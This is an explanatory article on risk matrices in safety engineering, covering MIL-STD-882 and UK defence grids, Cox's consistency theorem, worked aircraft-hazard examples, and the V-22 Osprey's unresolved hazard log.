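# Risk matrices and decisions about rare, high-impact failures

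## What a risk matrix is and which decisions it feeds

A risk matrix is a grid that assigns a priority, usually a colour, to each pair of a likelihood category and a severity category. Users first list what could go wrong with, for example, an aircraft, a hospital ward or a water supply. For each item, they pick a row for how likely it is and a column for how much harm it would do, then read the priority from the cell where the two meet. Red generally means act now and green means carry on. Armed forces, offshore oil operators, health services and the World Health Organization use versions of the matrix, and governments use similar tools to compile national risk registers.

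The method needs almost no mathematics and no data beyond a judgement, which largely explains its popularity. But since 2008, a series of papers has argued that the grid can rank hazards in the wrong order, in some conditions more often than random guessing would. The dispute depends on a few terms that people often use interchangeably in everyday speech.

### The terms

A hazard is a condition that can lead to an accident. A frayed winch cable is a hazard, and the accident is the cable snapping and breaking a loader's arm. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* points out that likelihood and severity strictly belong to the accident. Almost everyone still talks about rating hazards, though.

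Likelihood is how probable or frequent an event is over a stated period or amount of use. The period matters because a small risk per use adds up over many uses. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on each flight, the owner of 100 aircraft that make 20,000 flights each, or two million in total, should expect about two such events.

Severity is how much harm the event does if it happens, from a bruise to the loss of an aircraft with everyone aboard. Many hazards have several possible outcomes (a fire may hurt nobody or kill dozens), so an analyst has to choose which one to rate. Under the US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), better known as MIL-STD-882C, analysts rate the worst credible outcome.

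Expected loss is probability multiplied by loss, so a one-in-100 chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $10,000. Most critics of the risk matrix judge it by whether it ranks hazards with larger expected losses first. That standard is reasonable but contestable. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, traces the matrix's two axes to a 1981 definition by Kaplan and Garrick, which treats risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the outcome would be. Wall adds a fourth question, how the person deciding feels about that outcome. A small firm may dread a one-in-100 chance of losing $1 million far more than a certain bill for $10,000.

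An ordinal scale gives the order of its steps but not the distances between them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) uses the standard example of finishing places in a race, where the winner may have been a second ahead or ten minutes ahead. "Remote" and "Improbable" also form an ordinal scale, and numbering them 2 and 1 does not turn them into measurements. Many organisations still do arithmetic on such numbers. Wall reproduces a US Army grid that numbers likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequence from 1 to 4, then combines them into a score. He describes the score as a product, but the printed figures are a weighted sum of 0.4 times the likelihood number and 0.6 times the consequence number. A catastrophic event that almost never happens scores 2.8, and so does a marginal event that is highly likely. Nobody measured the two risks to establish that they are equal,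 and the scores match only because of the weights, for which Wall found no justification.

### Three hazards in the military grid

MIL-STD-882C has an appendix with several example grids. This one, with five rows for frequency and four columns for severity, is probably the best known (the standard prints the columns in the opposite order, with the worst on the left):

| Frequency | Negligible | Marginal | Critical | Catastrophic |
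| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | MEDIUM | HIGH | HIGH | HIGH |
| Probable | LOW | MEDIUM | HIGH | HIGH |
| Occasional | LOW | MEDIUM | HIGH | HIGH |
| Remote | LOW | LOW | MEDIUM | HIGH |
| Improbable | LOW | LOW | LOW | MEDIUM |

Take an imaginary military transport aircraft with three known hazards.

Crew members hit their heads on a low door frame every week, and the bruises need no treatment. The harm is less than a minor injury, so it belongs in the Negligible column, and its weekly occurrence puts it in the Frequent row. The cell where they meet is marked MEDIUM.

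The cargo winch's cable could snap and break a loader's arm. The programme counts a broken arm as a severe injury, which puts the risk in the Critical column. Maintenance staff think this accident is likely to happen at some time in the life of the aircraft, which is the definition of Occasional. The cell for Critical and Occasional is marked HIGH.

A fatigue crack could spread through the main beam of an aircraft's wing and take the wing off. Engineers rate the severity as Catastrophic because the failure could cause death or the loss of the system. They rate the probability as Improbable because they consider the failure so unlikely that they can assume it will never happen to this aircraft. In the matrix, that combination is a MEDIUM risk.

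The hazard that would kill everyone aboard therefore has the same rating as the door frame and a lower rating than the winch. If the engineers had chosen Remote ("unlikely but possible") for the crack, one row above Improbable, the rating would have been HIGH, yet no one on the programme can observe the border between those rows. In a companion grid, the Department of Defense gives example numbers for the rows. It puts that border at one in a million but gives no unit, so each programme has to decide whether that means per flight, per year or per lifetime.

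### Where the grid came from and where it stands

The Department of Defense issued the first MIL-STD-882 in July 1969, according to Smith's *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (2008). The department's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) already has separate headings for severity and probability. The risk matrix itself is usually dated to 1984, when the next edition, MIL-STD-882B, came out.

Similar grids now appear in many other standards. The Ministry of Defence collects examples from its own Defence Standard 00-56, the International Maritime Organization's guidelines for ships, and ISO 17776 for offshore oil and gas platforms. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) lists public health examples from the World Health Organization's guidance on acute health events and on drinking water, the drinking-water rules of Australia and of Alberta,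 Canada, and the UK National Health Service.

The current US edition is MIL-STD-882E. It dates from 2012, and the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is the amended text now in force. By 2024 a working group had listed 62 gaps in it, according to slides from the NDIA, the US defence industry's association, and an edition F may follow. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the original text of 882E, has four risk levels (High, Serious, Medium and Low), where the older grid had three. It also adds dollar values to the severity columns, so Catastrophic now means a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. Catastrophic is the highest column, so a crash that kills one pilot and a crash that kills 300 people both go there.

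The 2012 text recommends estimating likelihood from representative data on how often the event occurs, and using the verbal definitions where such data are missing. Improbable generally means less than one in a million. A new bottom row, Eliminated, is for hazards that designers have removed altogether. Training, warning signs and protective equipment cannot move a hazard into that row. Programmes must use this grid unless they get formal approval for a tailored one.

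The ratings of the three aircraft hazards barely change from edition to edition. They do change across the Atlantic, assuming that the British category names mean roughly what the American ones do:

| Hazard | MIL-STD-882C, grid above | MIL-STD-882C, numbered grid (1 is worst, 20 is best) | MIL-STD-882E | Defence Standard 00-56, Issue 2 (A is worst, D is best) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Door frame (frequent, negligible) | MEDIUM | 13 | Medium | B |
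| Winch cable (occasional, critical) | HIGH | 6 | Serious | B |
| Wing crack (improbable, catastrophic) | MEDIUM | 12 | Medium | C |

In the British grid the wing crack ranks below the bruises.

The general international standard is IEC 31010, a catalogue of risk assessment techniques whose current edition dates from 2019. The Ministry of Defence describes an example grid from it with five risk levels. Each level has a decision rule attached, such as how senior a manager must look at the hazard or how soon someone must respond. Vatanpour and colleagues quote the previous edition, which lists as strengths that the matrix is relatively easy to use and ranks risks quickly. The limitations it lists are that scales are hard to define unambiguously, that ratings vary significantly from person to person, and that risks cannot be added up, so no particular number of low risks equals a medium one.

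### Equal-risk lines

We can check whether MEDIUM is the wrong rating for the wing crack by comparing the expected losses from the three hazards over the life of one aircraft, using invented but plausible figures. Five hundred bumps on the door frame at $20 each cost $10,000. A 50% chance of a $400,000 winch injury has an expected loss of $200,000, and a one-in-a-million chance of a $300 million crash has an expected loss of $300. By this measure, the wing crack is by far the smallest of the three risks, and a MEDIUM rating is too high.

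The conclusion depends entirely on the one-in-a-million estimate, though. If the true chance is above one in 30,000, the crack is a bigger risk than the door frame, and if it is above one in 1,500, the crack is a bigger risk than the winch too.

An equal-risk line connects the likelihood and severity pairs that have the same expected loss. The line for $10,000 includes a sure loss of $10,000, a one-in-10 chance of losing $100,000, a one-in-100 chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion. For probability *p*, loss *L* and a constant *c*, the line is *p* × *L* = *c*. Taking logarithms gives log *p* + log *L* = log *c*. On a grid whose rows and columns each go up by a factor of ten, the line is therefore a straight diagonal, because one step down in likelihood cancels one step up in severity.

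The maritime grid builds on this. Each cell's score is the sum of a frequency index from 1 to 7 and a severity index from 1 to 4. A minor accident at frequency 7 scores 7 + 1 = 8, and a catastrophic accident at frequency 4 scores 4 + 4 = 8. Adding the indices is valid here, unlike in the Army's grid, because they represent logarithms, so their sum represents the logarithm of frequency times severity.

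Even a grid whose scales both rise in tenfold steps is coarse. The Ministry of Defence notes that the risk within a single cell of such a grid varies by a factor of 100. For example, a cell that covers probabilities from one in 1,000 to one in 100 and losses from $1 million to $10 million holds expected losses from $1,000 to $100,000. The example numbers in MIL-STD-882C are coarser at the rare end. The Remote row runs from one in 1,000 down to one in a million, so two hazards in it with identical losses can differ a thousandfold in expected loss.

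The wing crack is also a rare catastrophic failure, meaning that the harm is very severe and there are too few past cases to estimate its frequency by counting. Every method has trouble with such failures. A fleet that has made 100,000 flights has most likely lost no wings whether the true rate is one in a million flights or one in ten million, but the expected loss differs tenfold between the two. The Department of Defense faced a version of this problem with software in 1993. It held that historical data cannot supply the probability that a particular software function will fail, so the software grid in MIL-STD-882C replaces frequency rows with categories for how much control the software has over dangerous hardware. These range from full autonomy, with no chance for anyone to intervene, to no control at all. The worst score in the grid calls for heavy spending on analysis and testing,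 but does not by itself make the design unacceptable.

### Three jobs for one grid

Organisations use the matrix for three different jobs, often with the same picture.

Risk matrices are used to rank hazards for attention. The Ministry of Defence recommends a coarse sift early in a project, so that engineers spend their time on the hazards that seem to matter most. The order only has to be roughly right, and someone can move a hazard up later if it was ranked too low.

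Another decision is risk acceptance, in which someone with the authority to do so agrees to operate with a hazard as it stands. The grid reproduced above is for this decision. Krisper reprints it as a general example of a risk matrix, but in MIL-STD-882C it shows who may accept the risk that remains after the engineers have done what they can: the Service Acquisition Executive for HIGH, the Program Executive Officer, one level down, for MEDIUM, and the Program Manager for LOW. The standard has separate grids for ranking, including the numbered one, whose 20 values the Department of Defense admits it assigned "somewhat arbitrarily". Because the wing crack is rated MEDIUM, the Program Executive Officer may accept it, as with the bruises, while only the Service Acquisition Executive may accept the winch risk. Under 882E, a representative of the system's users must formally agree before anyone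 accepts a Serious or High risk, a requirement that covers the winch but not the wing crack.

The last use of a risk matrix is communication, since an executive can learn something from a coloured square on a slide in two seconds. The Ministry of Defence counts this among the method's advantages.

According to the same guidance, the matrix is good for comparing hazards within one system but ineffective for understanding absolute risk. This is a serious limitation when deciding whether to accept a risk, because the person signing needs to know how large the risk is as well as how it ranks. The guidance also includes a warning against relying on the matrix alone for complex or high-consequence issues.

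Acceptance is also more sensitive to how analysts list the hazards. If they split one fire hazard into ten, each a tenth as likely, each entry may drop a row and need a less senior signature, though the aircraft is unchanged. The Ministry calls this accident splitting. The grid also rates hazards one at a time, so fifty MEDIUMs may add up to more danger than a single HIGH without any cell showing it.

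A risk matrix communicates quickly, but it doesn't show how uncertain each rating is. A dot in a cell looks the same whether it rests on ten thousand recorded events or on one engineer's hunch. The Ministry suggests drawing error bars around the dot, which would at least show the executive that the wing crack might belong a row or two higher.

Researchers have proposed three responses to the matrix's faults. Some, including Vatanpour and colleagues, would keep using it, provided that users understand its faults and use it to inform their decisions, not determine them. Others would repair it by redrawing the categories and colours to satisfy explicit rules, such as the conditions that the risk analyst Anthony Cox published in 2008. Wall and Krisper would replace it with numerical estimates of probability and loss that include their uncertainty.

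## The case for using the matrix to sort and record hazards

Defenders of the matrix argue that teams lack the time and data to analyze every hazard in depth. A new aircraft or chemical plant has hundreds of hazards, most of which have never caused an accident on that design, and a thorough analysis of just one can take weeks. Teams therefore have to choose which hazards to analyze this way, and without a matrix, outsiders can't see why they chose those.

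The matrix requires assessors to judge likelihood and severity separately, and colleagues can challenge either judgement. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, gives an invented example about a leaking pipe in a staff kitchen. The assessors rate a minor injury from slipping on the water as Unlikely, then change this to Possible after finding in old incident reports that it has happened more than seven times in ten years. They also raise the consequence by one step because an internal committee would look into the injury, and the overall rating goes from Very Low to Low. Talbot, a security risk specialist who also promotes his own risk software, admits that this is a minor change and that calling a plumber would probably cost very little. But the assessors found their mistake because they had recorded a likelihood that they could check.

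Separate ratings also expose disagreement. In *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation*, a hospital study, five researchers each scored the severity and likelihood of safety threats found in simulation exercises. They met during the scoring to discuss their differences and agree on final ratings. The local clinical staff, who presumably knew most about how often each threat recurred, took no part in the scoring, so the ratings could not reveal any disagreement between them and the researchers.

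### A log of 200 hazards

Take the imaginary transport aircraft again, and give it 200 hazards instead of three. A team that spends ten minutes on each can rate them all in about 33 hours. Suppose it uses the three-level grid from MIL-STD-882C and ends up with these numbers of hazards in each cell:

| Frequency | Negligible | Marginal | Critical | Catastrophic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | 12 (MEDIUM) | 2 (HIGH) | 0 (HIGH) | 0 (HIGH) |
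| Probable | 20 (LOW) | 10 (MEDIUM) | 1 (HIGH) | 0 (HIGH) |
| Occasional | 16 (LOW) | 24 (MEDIUM) | 5 (HIGH) | 1 (HIGH) |
| Remote | 8 (LOW) | 26 (LOW) | 18 (MEDIUM) | 5 (HIGH) |
| Improbable | 4 (LOW) | 18 (LOW) | 16 (LOW) | 14 (MEDIUM) |

The simplest rule would send only the 14 HIGH hazards, including the winch cable, to detailed analysis. But another 14 hazards, including the wing crack, are catastrophic and Improbable, so they are among the 78 rated MEDIUM, along with the door frame. Under this rule, the team may never find out if it has badly underestimated the likelihood of one of those 14.

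A severity-first rule sends every catastrophic hazard to detailed analysis, whatever its likelihood. The team then analyzes all 20 catastrophic hazards and the eight other hazards rated HIGH. If each analysis takes an engineer three weeks, the 28 analyses take 84 weeks, compared with 600 for the full list. The other 172 hazards stay in the log with their ratings, and the team handles them by ordinary means, such as padding the door frame.

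The rule makes sense because severity is usually easier to judge than likelihood. Losing a wing would clearly kill the crew, but establishing whether the chance is one in 100,000 or one in ten million takes work. *Is there value in a ‘one size fits all’ approach to risk* (Nicholls and Carroll, 2017) describes the same difficulty in the chemical industry. Teams there go through a plant's design one parameter at a time, looking for what could go wrong. They usually agree on a severity category easily but can argue at length about frequency. Many teams therefore choose which events to study further by severity alone, and leave frequency to a later analysis of the plant's layers of protection.

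*A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* contains a similar override for robot safety. Any hazard with a severity score of 7 or more gets at least the measures for an "Increased" risk, which include an inspection and additional safeguards. Without the override, a hazard with a total risk score of 7 would count as Low, and the operator would only have to maintain existing controls.

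Nicholls and Carroll, drawing on an earlier paper by Prince, object that severity alone is little help in ranking hazards. All 20 catastrophic hazards in the log do tie under the severity-first rule, but that is acceptable if each one actually gets its analysis, because the analysis can then rank them.

A more serious weakness is that the rule depends heavily on the severity rating. If the team decides that the worst credible outcome of an Improbable cabin fire is a severe burn rather than a death, the fire drops from MEDIUM to LOW and gets no detailed analysis. Nicholls and Carroll also warn that rough early ratings can misdirect effort. An event that looked intolerable may turn out to be broadly acceptable after a proper analysis, while one that the team did not analyse in detail may have been the greater risk. Analysing a few of the 172 remaining hazards, chosen at random, would give the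 team some idea of how often this happens.

### The Ministry of Defence and IEC guidance

The UK Ministry of Defence warns against relying on the matrix alone for complex or high-consequence issues, but says it can still be used to identify the high-consequence ones for more detailed study. The Ministry does not define "high consequence" and has no rule that everything in the Catastrophic column must be studied further. Sending the whole column forward is nevertheless a simple way to follow its advice without arguing about each case.

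In the Ministry's process, analysts first estimate the likelihood and severity of each accident, using expert judgement, past data or detailed models, and then use the matrix to decide how much each one matters. The same matrix can therefore hold rough guesses early in a project and calculated probabilities later. Once the aircraft is in service, engineers can use it to rate new concerns that arise from incidents or design changes.

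Besides quick sorting and easy communication, the Ministry lists the advantage that one grid can cover injuries, environmental damage and financial loss, provided that users can express them all in common units such as money.

When a risk's place on the grid also determines who must accept it, senior managers see the main risks without reading about all 200. But raters then have a reason to rate low. The Ministry notes that experts who know the grid may, consciously or not, choose estimates that attract less scrutiny from management. A severity-first rule would weaken the incentive to understate likelihood but strengthen the incentive to understate severity.

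The Ministry also cautions against comparing ratings across systems, even when they share a grid, because one system may expose more people or be used more heavily than another. A HIGH rating on a trainer aircraft may represent a very different amount of danger from a HIGH rating on a troop carrier.

Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), which reproduces the current edition of IEC 31010 as a national standard, gives similar advice. It classes the matrix, like the risk register, as a technique for recording and reporting, and puts techniques for understanding likelihood and consequence in a separate group. It describes the matrix as a common screening tool when there are many risks, and as an option when data are insufficient or a fuller analysis isn't worth the effort. It also notes that rare, severe risks and frequent, minor ones can both need analysis, since small losses add up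 and the two kinds of risk can need quite different remedies.

The current edition lists ease of use and quick ranking as strengths, and adds that the matrix displays the significance of risks clearly and allows comparison between different types of consequence. Two of the eleven limitations it lists qualify these strengths. Designing a valid matrix takes good expertise, and comparing the level of risk across types of consequence is difficult. The IEC also warns that the matrix's subjective ratings are open to manipulation.

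If an organisation is willing to tolerate its worst outcome at some very low likelihood, the IEC advises it to make the bottom row of the grid at least that unlikely. Otherwise the grid will rate every activity that could lead to that outcome as intolerable, whatever safety measures are in place. But a grid that follows this advice has rows for likelihoods so low that people find them hard to imagine. An engineer may have a sense of what "once a year" means at a particular plant, but hardly anyone has a sense of "once in ten million flights". It is therefore better to use the grid to send a catastrophic hazard for analysis than to trust the row it is in.

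### The reply to the critics

Talbot accepts most of what the critics say. He agrees that matrices can give the same rating to very different risks and can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one. He replies that most of these faults matter only when people use the matrix on its own, which he says is rare. A matrix gives relative priorities, and a risk manager then decides what to do about them, weighing the cost and benefit of each remedy. He argues that it hardly matters whether a hazard in the top ten is third or fourth.

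This works well for sorting. In the log of 200, nobody needs to know whether the winch cable ranks fifth or ninth among the 28 hazards that go forward. Order matters much more at the cut-off, because hazards below it get no analysis. Talbot's reply does not cover hazards that the grid wrongly puts there.

He also argues that no tool can correctly compare more than a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He offers no evidence for this claim, and it is probably too strong. Numerical estimates can be badly wrong, but they at least distinguish between two hazards that the matrix puts in the same cell.

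In a later essay, Talbot (2023) blames many of the faults on bad design and misuse. He says some critics test poorly designed grids and fill them with vague entries. He argues that no tool could rate "severe losses of drilling fluid", an entry in one oil and gas study, because it has many possible causes and consequences. Similarly, "compromise of sensitive information" could mean a spy or a briefcase stolen from a car. An entry should name the source of the risk, the event, the asset and the consequence. Talbot expects independent teams to reach similar ratings when entries and definitions are clear, though he gives no data.

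He would also object to a log of 200 entries. He considers plotting 20 risks on a five-by-five grid very doable and plotting 200 not doable, and says that in his experience such lists shrink to between 30 and 50 once someone combines the overlapping entries. He is right that 200 dots on a slide are unreadable, but a spreadsheet can sort 200 entries. And if the team merges the wing crack with a dozen minor structural faults, the combined entry needs one severity and one likelihood, so the team may overlook the crack.

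The argument that the fault lies in how matrices are used is hard to test, because a defender can attribute any bad result to misuse. Talbot points out that many successful organisations have matrices, but unsuccessful ones may have them too, and he acknowledges that he found no evidence linking matrix use to how long an organisation survives. A better test is whether organisations generally meet the conditions he sets, such as clear definitions and other tools alongside the matrix.

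Kaya, Ward and Clarkson (2019), in *A Review of Risk Matrices Used in Acute Hospitals in England*, examined hospitals' risk assessment policies, procedures and strategies. They found many different matrices, some with designs that could make staff more likely to rank risks in the wrong order. They also concluded that hospitals may give too little guidance on how to use the matrices or deal with their known faults. The study did not cover completed assessments, so some staff may assess risks better or worse than the documents suggest.

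### When colours become decisions

The defence also assumes that the matrix is used only for screening. Several industries use it for more than that, partly because of official rules. In oil and gas, according to an article from the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), green usually means "acceptable", yellow means monitor and reduce if possible, and red means "unacceptable, mitigation required". *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* describes a similar scheme in the guidance for medical devices. A manufacturer must reduce a red risk before putting the device on the market, but need not consider reducing a green one further. The manufacturer must also set the boundaries between colours in advance, which at least prevents it from moving them to suit a finished product.

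Some clinicians have gone further and used a matrix to help choose interventions. *The risk matrix approach*, a favourable account from the Netherlands, describes a project in which 131 obstetric professionals helped develop guidelines. For some topics, the project used an adapted matrix to help decide on preventive and diagnostic interventions.

Official guidance allows wider uses of the matrix than Talbot describes, so it would be unfair to call them all misuse. The IEC says that a matrix can help determine whether a risk is broadly acceptable, and the Ministry of Defence uses its grid to determine who may accept a risk.

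Hazards can stay unresolved for years after they enter the log, as some have for the V-22 Osprey, a US military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026), testimony to Congress from its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the Osprey programme office had identified 79 system safety risk assessments since 2010, each combining a severity and a probability. By June 2025 the office had closed 45 of them, meaning that it had completed its safety measures and accepted the remaining risk. Of the 34 still unresolved, six were general hazards of military flying, such as bird strikes, which the office had accepted for the life of the programme. The other 28 had a median age of about nine years.

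According to the Navy's own review, as reported by the aviation news outlet The Air Current, the Osprey had 12 unresolved risks rated Catastrophic and Remote, more than any other Navy aircraft. It had another 16 rated Catastrophic and Improbable, the same cell as the imaginary wing crack. Six of the 12 Remote risks had already occurred, in a total of 74 in-flight events. Defense One (2025) quotes the review as finding that in five of the Osprey's 12 most serious accidents of the previous four years, risks that the programme had logged but not dealt with in time led to catastrophic outcomes.

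In these cases the matrix served the purpose its defenders claim for it. Engineers identified the hazards, rated them catastrophic and recorded them. At least one hazard also received a detailed numerical analysis. The Air Current reported that in December 2024 Marine, Air Force and Navy commanders signed acknowledgements of an assessment that estimated up to about seven catastrophic failures per million flight hours from flawed transmission gears. The aircraft returned to flight with additional restrictions. The failure came in the later steps, where someone has to fix the hazard or set a deadline for how long to accept it. A better matrix would not have supplied the money or the deadline. But Talbot's defence depends on those later steps, and here they were often slow or missing.

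The programme's own count is more favourable, with 29 catastrophic risks eliminated since 2006 and five serious ones downgraded, according to U.S. Marine Corps slides. Many entries in the log therefore did lead to action. NAVAIR, the Navy's air systems command, also said that its review had reaffirmed the aircraft's airworthiness under established controls. The Osprey is only one programme, and it attracted auditors because of its accidents, so other hazard logs may be better managed.

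The auditors also found hazards that the programme office had never entered in the matrix. Operating units had named maintenance and aircrew problems, such as overstretched mechanics and inexperienced pilots, among their top safety issues. The office treated these as outside the scope of its process because the individual services control staffing and training, so nobody analysed them as risks. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) recommended that the Department of Defense include such hazards in the process. The department agreed, but the recommendation was still open in July 2026.

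## Whether the grid can put risks in the right order

Talbot concedes that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, but he treats this as a minor fault. How serious it is depends on how often it happens and how large the errors are. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) mathematically compared the ratings in a grid with the expected losses of the hazards inside it.

He found that matrices can misorder hazards, giving a higher priority to the one with the lower expected loss. They also have range compression, giving the same rating to hazards whose expected losses differ greatly. For example, the imaginary transport aircraft's door frame and wing crack are both rated MEDIUM, though the door frame has 33 times the expected loss.

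### Two fuel leaks

Krisper retells an example from Cox's paper of misordering in the MIL-STD-882C grid. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The small leak happens 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 times a week, and 840 ounces is 52.5 pounds, so it loses more than five times as much fuel as the large one.

Both leaks arguably belong in the Frequent row. There is no higher row, so the small leak gets no higher rating for happening 840 times as often as the large one, and only severity separates them. An ounce of fuel is Negligible, which makes the small leak MEDIUM. Ten pounds is Marginal or Critical, which makes the large leak HIGH. The large leak therefore ranks above the small one, even though it loses 10 pounds a week and the small one loses 52.5.

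A defender of the grid could point out that the error disappears if the team describes the hazard better. Logged as one continuous loss of 52.5 pounds a week, the small leak should get a severity at least as high as the large leak's. But a team that has worked out both weekly totals no longer needs the grid to compare them. A better objection is that total fuel may be the wrong measure, since ten pounds in one pool can feed a fire, while 840 separate ounces may evaporate. However, Krisper presents the leaks as environmental hazards, and the weekly total seems a fair measure of pollution.

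### Cox's three conditions

Cox then asked what a grid would need to agree at least roughly with expected loss. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a post for project managers on the blog Eight to Late, explains his three conditions, which use red for the top category and green for the bottom one.

Weak consistency requires every hazard in a red cell to have a higher expected loss than every hazard in a green cell. This is a modest requirement, because a yellow hazard can still have a lower expected loss than a green one or a higher one than a red hazard.

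Betweenness requires that a small increase in likelihood and severity never moves a hazard directly from green to red. On the grid, any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red cell must pass through a cell of another colour.

Consistent colouring is based on the idea that hazards with equal expected losses should have the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, because equal-risk lines slope downwards while the borders between cells are horizontal and vertical. Cox therefore applies the idea only to the extreme colours. A cell is red if it contains expected losses at least as high as those in other red cells and none as low as those in any green cell. The reverse rule applies to green, and all other cells get an intermediate colour.

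The first of two lemmas that follow from weak consistency alone is that no red cell can share an edge with a green one. Suppose a red cell sits immediately to the right of a green cell, where severity is higher. Two hazards just either side of the border have almost the same severity, but the green one can be near the top of its cell and the red one near the bottom. The green hazard is then clearly more likely and has the higher expected loss, which breaks weak consistency. If the cells are one above the other, the same argument works with likelihood and severity swapped. A weakly consistent grid with both red and green cells therefore needs at least one more colour to separate them.

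### Why the bottom row cannot be red

The other lemma has more serious consequences for rare catastrophic failures. It rules out red cells in the bottom row, where likelihood is lowest, and in the left column, where severity is lowest. Eight to Late proves it by drawing an equal-risk line near the bottom left corner, but simple arithmetic also works. Suppose the bottom row of a grid covers every probability from zero up to some limit, and one cell in that row is red.

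1. Choose any hazard in a green cell that has an expected loss above zero, and call that expected loss *g*.
2. Choose a loss that belongs in the red cell, and call it *L*. It may be enormous, but it is a finite number.
3. The row reaches down to zero, so the red cell also contains hazards with loss *L* and a probability below *g*/*L*.
4. The expected loss of such a hazard is below (*g*/*L*) × *L*, which is *g*. A red hazard therefore has a lower expected loss than a green one, which contradicts weak consistency.

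So a matrix that meets Cox's conditions cannot give its top rating to any event in such a row, however severe. Suppose the Department of Defense had rated the Improbable and Catastrophic cell HIGH, and some LOW hazard on the aircraft had an expected loss of $100. A wing failure that costs $300 million has an expected loss below $100 if its probability is below one in three million. The Improbable row includes such probabilities, so the grid would no longer be weakly consistent.

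The same argument applies to the left column, where severity can shrink to zero. A harm can be too small to deserve a red rating however often it happens.

### The theorem, and how real grids compare with it

Taken together, the three conditions are stricter. Cox's theorem, which concerns grids with at least three colours, states that every cell in the left column and the bottom row must be green, and that no cell in the second column from the left or the second row from the bottom can be red. For a three-by-three grid with three colours, that leaves only one possible design:

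| Likelihood | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low | Green | Green | Green |

A four-by-four grid with three colours also has only one colouring that meets the conditions. Its left column and bottom row are green, the four cells in the top right corner are red, and the other five are yellow. Eight to Late calls the result "quite amazing", because people usually colour these grids by intuition but the conditions allow no choice.

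The MIL-STD-882C grid satisfies both lemmas. It has no HIGH cell in the Negligible column or the Improbable row, and no HIGH cell shares an edge with a LOW one. But it doesn't satisfy the theorem. Under the theorem, the wing crack and the door frame would be rated LOW instead of MEDIUM, and hazards that are Remote and Catastrophic could not be rated HIGH.

A LOW rating suits the wing crack's expected loss, but it would also require only the Program Manager to sign for the crack. Cox's conditions make the colours agree better with the estimates without improving the estimates themselves.

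A grid can satisfy both lemmas and still break weak consistency, because the lemmas concern only where the colours are, not how wide the rows are. The Remote row in the military grid is wide enough to cause this. A two-in-a-million chance of losing a $10 million drone has an expected loss of $20 and is HIGH, as a Remote and Catastrophic hazard. A one-in-2,000 chance of minor damage costing $100,000 has a larger expected loss, $50, but is LOW, as a Remote and Marginal hazard.

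Risk matrices in the oil and gas industry are no better. According to the SPE article, most of the papers it examined coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

### A grid that is worse than guessing

Cox's best-known claim is that a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that a coin toss would rank hazards better. His example is a two-by-two grid in which probability and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5. Risk is rated low where both are below 0.5, high where both are above it, and medium in the other two cells.

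Suppose that more severe hazards are always less likely, with probability = 0.75 − severity. A hazard with severity *s* then has an expected loss of *s* × (0.75 − *s*). The loss is 0.125 when *s* is 0.25 or 0.5. It is higher between those values, with a peak of about 0.141 at *s* = 0.375, and lower outside them.

The hazards between those two values are also the only ones in the low cell, because they are the only ones whose probability and severity are both below 0.5. All the others are medium. No hazard is high, since the two numbers add up to only 0.75. The table gives seven points along the line:

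| Severity | Probability | Expected loss | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Every low hazard here has an expected loss above 0.125 and every medium hazard has one below it, so whenever the grid separates two hazards, it puts them in the wrong order. A team would do better by reversing the grid's ranking. The grid still satisfies weak consistency, because every possible high hazard has an expected loss above 0.25 and every possible low hazard has one below it. It fails betweenness, as does every two-by-two grid, because a diagonal line through the centre passes from low to high without crossing medium.

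How much of this is the grid's fault? The same grid does fairly well on other hazards. If probability and severity are independent of each other and evenly spread between 0 and 1, two hazards picked at random compare as follows, alongside two picked at random from Cox's line:

| Outcome for a random pair | Hazards spread evenly over the grid | Hazards on Cox's line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings in the right order | 57.7% | 0% |
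| Ratings in the wrong order | 4.8% | 44.4% |
| Same rating | 37.5% | 55.6% |

If the team tosses a coin to break ties, it ranks about 76% of pairs correctly in the first case and 28% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing in both. The grid's accuracy therefore depends on how likelihood and severity are related among the team's hazards, which a team with a matrix but no data doesn't know.

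The grid works well when severity and probability are positively correlated, meaning that the more severe hazards are also the more likely ones. If probability always equalled severity, every hazard rated high in the two-by-two grid would have a larger expected loss than every hazard rated low, and none would be rated medium. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher that sells risk software, quotes Cox as saying that matrices can be very useful in this case.

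Unfortunately, negative correlation is probably more common. Vatanpour and colleagues expect it in many or even most uses of matrices, because organisations have already worked to make their most severe hazards rare. The aircraft fits this pattern, since bruises happen weekly and wing failure is a one-in-a-million event. Krisper advises assessors to avoid correlated factors, which is hard when the factors are likelihood and severity.

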